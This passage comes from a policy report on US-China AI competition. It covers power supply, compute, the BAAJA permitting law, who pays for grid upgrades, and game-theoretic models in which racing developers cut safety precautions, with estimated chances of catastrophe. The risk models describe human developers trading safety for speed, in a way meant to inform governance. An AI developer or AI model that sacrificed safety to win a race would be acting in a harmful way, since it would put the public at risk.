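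Chinese AI's current electricity use also suggests that a lack of power is not what holds it back. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If China had 15% of the computing power and needed 2.3 times as much electricity per unit, Chinese AI would have used less than 9 GW, an amount of generating capacity that China adds about every eight days.

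### Could the American grid still lose the contest?

Some analysts think the shortage of power is the more serious problem in the long run. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls power "now the significant binding constraint on AI progress". It proposes that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by improvements in how efficiently the whole system uses it. The United States has the advantage in efficiency for now. With the chips in the example, China would need to use 2.3 times as much power for AI to match the United States. China could easily supply that power, so the argument that power matters more becomes much stronger if Chinese factories become able to make enough chips.

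AI companies share the concern, though like Google they would benefit from help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system was not equipped for such rapid growth. Fifty gigawatts is well above the total capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Electrical transformers that took two to two and a half years to arrive before the AI boom can now take four or five. China is the largest producer of this equipment, so the United States may have to buy from China to build quickly.

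Epoch AI's 2025 article makes the best case that these problems are surmountable. Epoch attributes the long stagnation of the American power supply to weak demand rather than an inability to build. If regulators had stopped companies from getting the electricity they wanted, prices should have risen sharply, but after inflation they barely changed in 20 years. China's economy, by contrast, needed far more power each year. What the two countries built in that period is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what the United States could build if it had to. The same objection applies to the 80-times figure, although interregional lines have also faced real legal obstacles.

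Epoch then adds up what could be available by 2030, when it thinks AI might need 100 GW:

- **Gas:** two of the three largest turbine manufacturers plan to produce over 200 GW of turbines by 2030. They sell all over the world, however, and American customers recently provided only 20 to 40% of their revenue. If those shares held, 40 to 80 GW would go to the United States, and not all of it to AI.
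- **Solar:** at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, developers would install 200 GW in five years. Epoch divides this by five to allow for nights and clouds, which leaves 40 GW.
- **Flexible demand:** one study found that the existing grid could supply about 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at the busiest times. Epoch admits that the study may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this on such a scale.

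The three numbers add up to well over 100 GW, but none of them is solid. Epoch makes a more persuasive argument that AI companies can afford to pay extra to get power sooner. Small gas turbines can cost over 50% more than the efficient kind, but they can be running in 18 to 24 months instead of 36 to 48. Elon Musk's company xAI rented gas generators before it had a grid connection, ran turbines before it had permits, and imported a dismantled power plant. These methods are dirty, and running turbines without permits raises an obvious legal question, but they got the computers running. Epoch concludes that power shortages will add months, not years, to construction times.

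That conclusion has held up reasonably well for the companies with the most money. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), that he expected those two American companies to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other buyers. This is only a forecast, but it would make little sense if the American grid were about to stop them.

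The Carnegie study gives some support to both sides. It finds that a year's delay costs more than doubling the price of power, which explains why companies pay for shortcuts. But it also ranks countries by how profitable a new data center would be, and the United States shares the top places with the United Arab Emirates. One extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, so a delay of months is enough to change where a company builds.

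Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States doesn't have to supply all the electricity for AI itself, a point that most of the debate about China's grid misses. American companies could build in Canada or Finland, so democracies could pool their power plants, land and capital. So far this is mostly a plan. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon campus in Indiana, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known sites. Whether democracies should lead in AI is a separate question, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that they should, partly for safety reasons.

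### How much does compute decide?

A large lead in computing power produces a surprisingly small lead in AI models. Noahpinion's *China is winning the other tech race* quotes an estimate from *The Economist* that American models are eight to ten months ahead of Chinese ones on private tests, but only about four months ahead on public ones. If the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China, something other than computing power must be keeping Chinese models close.

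Better methods are probably a large part of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has data that outsiders lack. He also says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If an American chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 50,000 of them could do 10²⁶ in 23 days, using about 100 megawatts. With the weaker Chinese chips in the example, the same run would take 150,000 chips and 230 megawatts. China can certainly supply 230 megawatts, and it probably has the chips too.

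Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which need chips. A lab may train thousands of small models to find an idea that improves the large one. It also needs chips to serve its customers, whose payments fund the research. A country with more chips can therefore try more ideas, but its rivals learn some of them from published papers or by studying its models, without paying for the failed experiments.

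Electricity affects the lead only through this chain, and China is currently limited by its supply of chips. That could change within a decade. If Chinese factories began producing efficient chips in large numbers, China could run them on power it already has, while American developers would still be waiting for transformers. New transmission would then be valuable to the United States, but an interregional line that a utility starts planning now would open between about 2034 and 2039. For the next few years, gas turbines, flexible data centers and export controls on chips will probably affect the contest far more than the kind of power line originally counted in Porat's number.

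## What has Washington granted, and on what terms?

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which gives Google much of what it had asked Congress for on permitting and power lines. The law also requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and in October Google had declined to endorse it. The White House and federal agencies had already acted on some of Google's other requests. Congress gave the company only part of what it wanted on tax credits.

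| What Google wanted | What happened | Main official justification |
|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental reviews, fewer lawsuits | Executive order for large data centers (2025); BAAJA for most infrastructure (2026) | Dominance in AI in 2025; lower bills and jobs in 2026 |
| Federal approval of interstate power lines | BAAJA widens federal authority | Rising demand and electricity prices |
| Permits that stay valid | BAAJA protects permits already issued | Certainty for developers |
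| Faster connections for flexible data centers | Federal rulemaking from October 2025 | American AI and manufacturing |
| Tax credits for clean power | Congress kept them for nuclear, geothermal and batteries, and cut them short for wind and solar | Cost, reliability and dependence on China |

### The White House acts first

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. *Winning the Race* connects electricity with China more directly than Google's submission did. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that American dominance in AI depends on changing this.

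Several of the plan's recommendations match Google's. The administration wanted new exclusions from environmental review, better use of existing power lines, priority for geothermal and nuclear plants, and more electricians. But the government had received over 10,000 submissions, and other technology companies had made similar requests, so the overlap is weak evidence that Google changed anyone's mind. The plan had no legal force of its own.

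An executive order that Trump signed the same day covered data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power lines and plants that serve them. It told agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could apply to these projects and to offer federal land for them. Agencies also had to presume that a federal loan or grant worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger environmental review. The order's stated aims were technological dominance and national security.

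The order helped less than it might seem, because a data center on private land often needs no federal environmental review and the order could not shorten a utility's queue. It favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and left out wind and solar. On the same day, the Energy Department cancelled a conditional $4.9 billion loan guarantee for Grain Belt Express, a planned line to carry power from Kansas to states farther east. The cancellation suggests that China's lead in long-distance transmission was not the administration's main worry.

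In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, which is close to what Google had asked Congress to put into law.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to direct FERC to write rules for connecting large customers to the grid. He proposed faster studies for data centers that agree to cut their consumption when power is short, much as Google had suggested. He also proposed charging large customers the full cost of the network upgrades they cause. State regulators replied that connecting retail customers of any size is their job. *FERC Forcing Techbros' Data Centers to the "Grid Edge"* (2026), a user's post on the industry site Energy Central, described the commission in June as ready to claim as much authority as federal law allows, while staying out of retail rate design.

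### What happened to the tax credits?

In its 2025 energy paper, Google asked Congress to keep the federal tax credits for clean electricity. The tax law that Trump signed two months later, on July 4, 2025, kept the full credit for nuclear, geothermal and battery projects that begin construction by the end of 2033. Wind and solar developers had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or else finish by the end of 2027.

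If a 400-megawatt solar farm costs $500 million, a 30% credit covers $150 million of it. A developer who loses the credit has to charge more for the power or build less.

Google therefore kept the support for the firm power it says it needs around the clock, but lost much of the support for the kinds of plant that developers can build fastest. Washington cited China as a reason to restrict the credits. Congress denied them to projects that rely too heavily on Chinese suppliers, and the administration complained that wind and solar made the country dependent on supply chains that foreign adversaries control. A company that wants more power to compete with China could reasonably have hoped that Washington would see the rivalry as a reason to keep the credits.

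### Who pays for the grid?

A new data center can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, or raise them by making the grid more expensive. The grid in the earlier example costs $1 billion a year and supplies 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Suppose a new data center uses another 2 billion, and the utility may have to spend $300 million a year on new lines and plants to serve it. The last column is for a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

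| Case | Grid cost for existing customers | Change in household's annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 10.0 cents per kWh | None |
| Data center needs no new equipment | 8.3 cents | $175 less |
| Everyone shares the $300 million equally per kWh | 10.8 cents | $88 more |
| Data center pays the $300 million, plus $50 million toward the old grid | 9.5 cents | $53 less |
| Data center closes and leaves others to pay for the equipment | 13.0 cents | $315 more |

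The last three cases use the same physical equipment under different contracts, so the argument is mostly about rules and guarantees.

Google's claim that data centers can lower electricity rates relies on research by the consultancy E3, which also published *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), an empirical study of how data centers use the grid. In an earlier study for Amazon, E3 found that the data centers it examined paid utilities more than they cost to serve. Amazon's funding doesn't make E3's arithmetic wrong, but a company is unlikely to commission a study of its worst contracts. Even a memo that the data center developer CloudHQ hosts on its website limits the benefit to cases where a utility can serve the new demand "without major new investment".

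More independent evidence comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers found that US states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have better price trends than other states. A speaker at a House hearing in April 2026 cited the laboratory's work to argue that data centers reduce costs, according to the transcript *AI and the Grid* (2026). But much of that growth took place on grids with spare capacity. An average price can also fall without lowering household bills. If a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents and then sells a data center 2 billion at 6 cents, its average price drops to 9.3 cents, but every household pays the same as before.

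Wiseman and McHale (2026), writing in a Harvard law journal, conclude that the large customers who get connected are pushing up other people's rates, though they accept that such customers could in theory pay for an energy "renaissance" that benefits everyone. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined connection projects for data centers in seven states in 2024 and found that utilities had passed about $4.3 billion in costs on to customers in general. These costs were for local connections, which are supposed to be the easiest to assign to the data center that caused them.

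A data center can also raise other customers' bills even when it pays for all the wires it needs. The grid operator PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available, and it charges the cost to all the utilities it serves. When demand rises faster than supply, the price rises for everyone. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay a large part of it. A company's promise to pay for its own infrastructure doesn't cover this cost unless the company also brings enough new power plants online at about the same time as its data centers.

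The two sides are partly describing different periods. The evidence that growth lowers prices comes mostly from years when grids had spare capacity, but utilities now expect demand that will require a lot of new equipment. That makes the older results a weak guide to the next five years and gives households good reason to want the terms in writing.

Those terms can be hard to see. In Michigan, the utility DTE promised that a data center for Stargate, OpenAI's construction program, would absorb all the new costs of serving it, including batteries. When a reporter for Heatmap, an energy news site, asked whether the project would need network or transmission upgrades, DTE's spokeswoman did not answer. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a set of recommendations hosted by Vanderbilt University, proposes putting all rates and terms for large customers into public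 tariffs, the price schedules that regulators approve.

### From a pledge to a law

Google uses two arrangements of its own to answer these complaints. Its Capacity Commitment Framework, which a utility first adopted in early 2025, requires large customers to guarantee the money for the power and equipment a utility builds to serve them. Indiana regulators approved similar rules that February, after negotiations that included Google. Those rules require very large customers of one utility to sign up for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This protects households against most of the last case in the table, at least until the contract ends.

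The Clean Transition Tariff, which Google introduced in 2024, addresses the cost of power from expensive new plants but not the cost of transmission. Suppose a utility's ordinary power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and power from a new geothermal plant costs 9 cents. The utility signs a contract with the plant, and Google pays the extra 4 cents, so other customers don't. Google and the utility NV Energy developed the tariff for a 115-megawatt geothermal project in Nevada.

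The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is broader and looser. Google signed it in March 2026 and promised to pay for all the power its data centers use and for any new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth". It also accepted the pledge's call to "build, bring, or buy" new energy supplies, and made promises about local jobs, efficiency and grid reliability. A summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee dismissed the developers' commitments as "just a promise" and asked how exactly they would pay.

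Latitude Media describes new state tariffs for data centers as essentially binding versions of the pledge. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (2026), a study of options for FERC, predicts that state tariffs will remain the main way to turn large customers' stated willingness to pay into commitments that a utility can enforce.

Two bills in Congress took different approaches. The House bill required state commissions only to consider making customers of 100 megawatts or more pay for power plants, local wires and transmission. The committee approved it unanimously, although the industry disliked some late changes (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). The full House passed the bill in September. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection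 bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, then blocked that bill in the Senate because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. His alternative, the GRID Savings Act, covered only transmission and only customers of 150 megawatts or more, but it directed FERC to write binding rules. BAAJA, which he introduced with three other senators the same month, also relies on FERC.

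### The permitting law

Most of BAAJA's nearly 500 pages have nothing to do with data centers. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes how the law limits lawsuits by a project's opponents. They used to have six years to challenge a federal environmental review in court, and a judge who found a serious flaw could cancel the approval and stop construction. Now they have 150 days and can sue only if they commented during the public comment period, and the court can only send a flawed review back to the agency for correction.

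Developers get certainty sooner, which will lower the cost of financing a transmission line, but agencies face weaker consequences for careless work. Neighbors who discover a problem in the eighth month have no remedy under these provisions. Even if neighbors win in court, construction may continue while the agency fixes its paperwork.

Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the law also expands federal authority to approve certain large transmission projects and to oversee utilities' planning, and protects permits that agencies have already issued. Google had asked for all three. The Senate version that Colman described in October would also have required utilities to install advanced transmission technology where possible, which Google had also requested.

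According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), Section 2107 requires FERC to make large data centers pay for the power they use and for any grid work they make necessary. States may use that money to lower rates for other customers. Utilities must also report separately how much electricity they sell to data centers, which would supply some of the information that Eric Masanet told Congress was missing. Heinrich's office, citing a report by Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers could contribute $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy.

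That estimate is a reason to doubt that the pledge was enough. If data center companies were already going to pay their full share of transmission costs, requiring them to do so would not raise another $35 billion. But the estimate comes from the bill's sponsor, and it may count shared regional lines that companies don't regard as "directly driven" by their growth.

This could help explain why Google supported writing the pledge into federal law in June but declined to endorse BAAJA in October. Google may prefer contracts it negotiates with each utility to a formula that FERC imposes. It may also have wanted to avoid a fight with many Democrats and most large environmental groups. Hanna didn't tell Politico that the payment rules were the reason, so Google's opposition to them is only a plausible guess.

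Kircher and Cha (2026), two academics who opposed the bill, argue in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the rules are too weak. They point out that transmission makes up only about 15% of a retail electricity bill. For the other 85%, the law mostly suggests steps that states may take. It does nothing for households whose gas bills rise because data centers burn more gas. Kircher and Cha also worry that charging data centers for the grid will encourage developers to leave it and run their own gas turbines.

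The first two objections are strong, but the third is weaker because the charge is small compared with the cost of waiting. If data centers averaged 60 gigawatts over the decade, $55 billion would come to about $9 million a year for a 100-megawatt site. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, opening such a site a year late costs more than $500 million. Developers will leave the grid mainly because they can't get a connection in time, and the law might shorten that wait.

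The Senate passed the bill on November 19 by 62 votes to 33. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reports that the House followed on December 1, by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor. Supporters hurried because any version of the bill was less likely to pass once Democrats took control the following year.

Congress may already be narrowing the payment rules. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill without a recorded vote. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. Lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental group, think the wording might cover all cloud services, including Google Cloud, and the computers that answer chatbot users' questions, though they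 say the effect is uncertain. If they are right about the wording, Google would get the faster permits without having to follow the payment rules. Both Johnson and Earthjustice opposed BAAJA. The House is due to vote on the follow-up bill around December 8, and it would need a two-thirds majority to pass.

Even without the exemption, little will change immediately, because agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures. Geman expects new lobbying over transmission planning and what data centers should pay. Environmental groups fear that the administration will use its discretion to keep obstructing wind and solar farms.

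### Did the China argument persuade voters?

Opposition to data centers grew quickly while officials and executives talked about a race. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Local fights spread to hundreds of towns and became a major issue in the November midterms. Many of the Democrats who won had promised to protect people from higher electricity bills.

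Data centers also lost nearly all of November's local ballot measures, but these are a poor sample of the country because they tend to appear where opponents have already organized. People's usual objections to construction near their homes, even of useful things, would not explain a rise of 29 percentage points in one year.

None of this directly tests the China argument, because opposition might have grown faster without it. A proper test would ask two similar groups about a local data center after telling only one of them about China. People can want the United States to lead in AI and still vote against a noisy data center that might raise their electricity bills. Any benefit of leading would go to the whole country, while the noise and the substation would be in one town.

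Politicians' behavior is more informative. Within hours of BAAJA's release, its opponents planned to tie it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript cited by Heatmap. The bill's supporters answered that it would make data centers pay, and some claimed it wouldn't help data centers at all. Supporters could have boasted about helping data centers if they had thought voters wanted to beat China by building them quickly. Both sides seem to have assumed that an association with data centers would lose votes.

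The official case for the law followed the same logic. According to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), senators wanted to meet rising demand and lower electricity prices. The title of the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) emphasized household costs, whereas the title of the 2025 plan had referred to a race. At the April hearing, the speaker who cited the Berkeley laboratory had tried to combine the two arguments, warning that China's heavy investment to surpass the United States made it vital for new data centers to lower people's costs.

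Google made its own case locally after the election. On November 9, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google pushes ahead with plans for $17 billion Wyoming data center* that the company had promised to pay for all of the site's power, cool the computers with air to protect the water supply, and provide millions of dollars in local taxes and education grants.

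## How can a race make AI less safe?

The new permitting law deals with power lines and electricity bills. It does not address the danger Google DeepMind's researchers described, that developers will take less care because they fear a rival. Since at least 2013, researchers have used mathematical models to explain how competition can push developers into risks that none of them wants. There is less evidence about real developers, and it comes mostly from news reports and the companies' own policies.

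### Two teams and one prize

Many papers on AI races build on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

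Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can wait or overtake:

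- **Waiting:** the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower values that at 1 − *e*. Waiting is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Overtaking:** the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. Since it values its own success at 1, overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ.

The follower overtakes if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to that level without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Taking fewer would only make a disaster more likely in a race it is already winning. So:

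leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, both teams would be better off if the follower could promise to stay behind. The leader could then choose complete safety, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4. But the follower would be tempted to break the promise, because overtaking a completely safe leader would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.7. The leader knows this, so it cuts its precautions in half.

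In the formula, a larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. People who want the United States to race usually focus on the lead, while critics of race talk worry about enmity. But a national effort could increase both. If it doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Losing would presumably also matter less to a team if the winner had to share the proceeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who agree in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

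### More teams and more information

To calculate the risk before anyone knows who will lead, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
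|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. If all teams can see each other's capability, having more of them tends to narrow the gap between the top two, so the winner has less room to take safety precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

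Information also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the modelers. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting a corner. If it knows that a rival is just behind, the same corner may decide the race. (When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.)

The result about information depends on each team choosing its precautions once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide over time how fast to advance. If the firms can't see each other's capabilities, they find it harder to keep to a slower pace, because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. They race endlessly if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. This model seems closer to the situation of AI developers,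 who make decisions repeatedly and watch each other's releases.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews other research that models races between countries, and reports that uncertainty and competition can together give a country reason to deploy risky systems or invest too little in safety. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 2013 model that governments should withhold information from each other.

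### What happens when the race has no single finish?

In the 2013 model, one team wins the only prize at a single moment. A real developer can earn billions of dollars from an AI system that is worse than its competitor's. According to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, and rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If that is right, being first is worth less than it is in the model, and developers have less reason to take risks to get there. But a race with no end can also keep them under pressure for years.

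The model also leaves out that developers can learn to make AI safer if they have time. It treats safety only as something that slows development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses two concepts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why this matters. A developer's capability frontier is how powerful its systems are, and its safety range is how powerful a system it could handle safely. The developer is in danger when the frontier moves beyond the range. AI systems can help with safety research, but if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation before the next one replaces it, so they know less about safety by the time they reach any given level of capability.

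Gan tries to estimate the effect of racing by modeling the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power each lab used to make its AI systems more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

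These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the labs in his model race at the assumed speed. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that speed. His explanation of why labs hurry is more useful. Each lab wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When Gan removes these two motives in turn and averages over the order of removal, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

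In the model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals slow down only partway. Putting more computing power into safety also has a limited effect if the race continues at the same speed. Even if every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the assumed level, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

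Google and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Gan accepts that audits can reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but in his model the accord does not slow the race.

Even in Gan's model, slowing down does not always make AI safer, and the case for it depends on using the extra time well. Some of the danger comes from creating a new system whose properties nobody knows, and some from keeping a powerful system in use. If most of the danger came from systems already in use, and researchers learned little during a delay, the delay would expose people to that danger for longer.

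### Do people behave as the models predict?

Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play an AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers likewise move faster over many rounds but bear the risk themselves.

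Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% made about as many unsafe choices as those who faced 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just done so.

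The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. It also appeared only among players who had chosen safely in the previous round, and was slightly reversed among those who had just taken a risk. The participants were not AI developers, and patterns that researchers find after their original predictions fail need a new test. The finding that players respond to their opponent's last move deserves more confidence, partly because it fits many earlier studies of cooperation.

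*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies that research to AI companies. It identifies five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate on safety: they gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if everyone is careless, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by being careless alone, and trust each other to be careful.

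These payoffs for one developer show how the conditions interact:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 5 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 7 | 1 |

Here the developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Suppose regulators or customers penalize carelessness, so that being careless alone earns 4 instead of 7. The developer now prefers to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If being careful alone also earns 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to 33%.

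In the second case, the outcome depends on trust. A developer will be careful if it sees a 60% chance that its rival will be, but not if it sees a 40% chance. If the rival reasons the same way, each side's suspicion gives the other a good reason to be careless. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much developers' interests conflict. They think this is especially important between countries with different languages and cultures.

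### Can talk of a race start one?

A speech about beating China can change what each side expects of the other, even though it doesn't change anyone's computing power. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the first to examine the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers could cut corners on safety and governance and that the risk of conflict could grow. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argued that calling AI development an "AI arms race" misrepresents its risks and adds new ones.

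Race talk can also raise enmity by making a rival's success seem intolerable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it because they considered falling behind even worse. That would be an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

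There is a little direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a second-hand account of one remark, but it describes the process that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

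American companies have more openly used the race as an argument against safety rules at home. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that campaigned in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

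Transformer is not neutral, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and the article draws on research that its author and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the campaign and the submission are public.

### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force. After the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that they could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

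In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and overtook the American one around 1970. It had other reasons to do so, so the false alarm about a Soviet lead was at most one cause of the later arms race.

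In the two-team model, a leader that underestimates its lead takes too few precautions. If its true lead is 0.6 but it believes the lead is 0.3, at an enmity of 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.3, half the level its true lead would allow. Better information would make this leader safer. That differs from the general result about information because the 2013 model assumes that teams make no systematic mistakes about each other.

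Rendall and colleagues say the AI industry's lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite photos can show a large data center, but not how good its models are or what the government intends to do with them. An exaggerated fear about AI could therefore last longer than fear of the missile gap did.

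The comparison has limits. American officials were wrong about the number of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union was a hostile rival with nuclear weapons, and it encouraged the belief that it was ahead.

### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He fears that the story could become true because people believe it. He also warns that the pressure to be first may lead developers to cut corners and ignore risks (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

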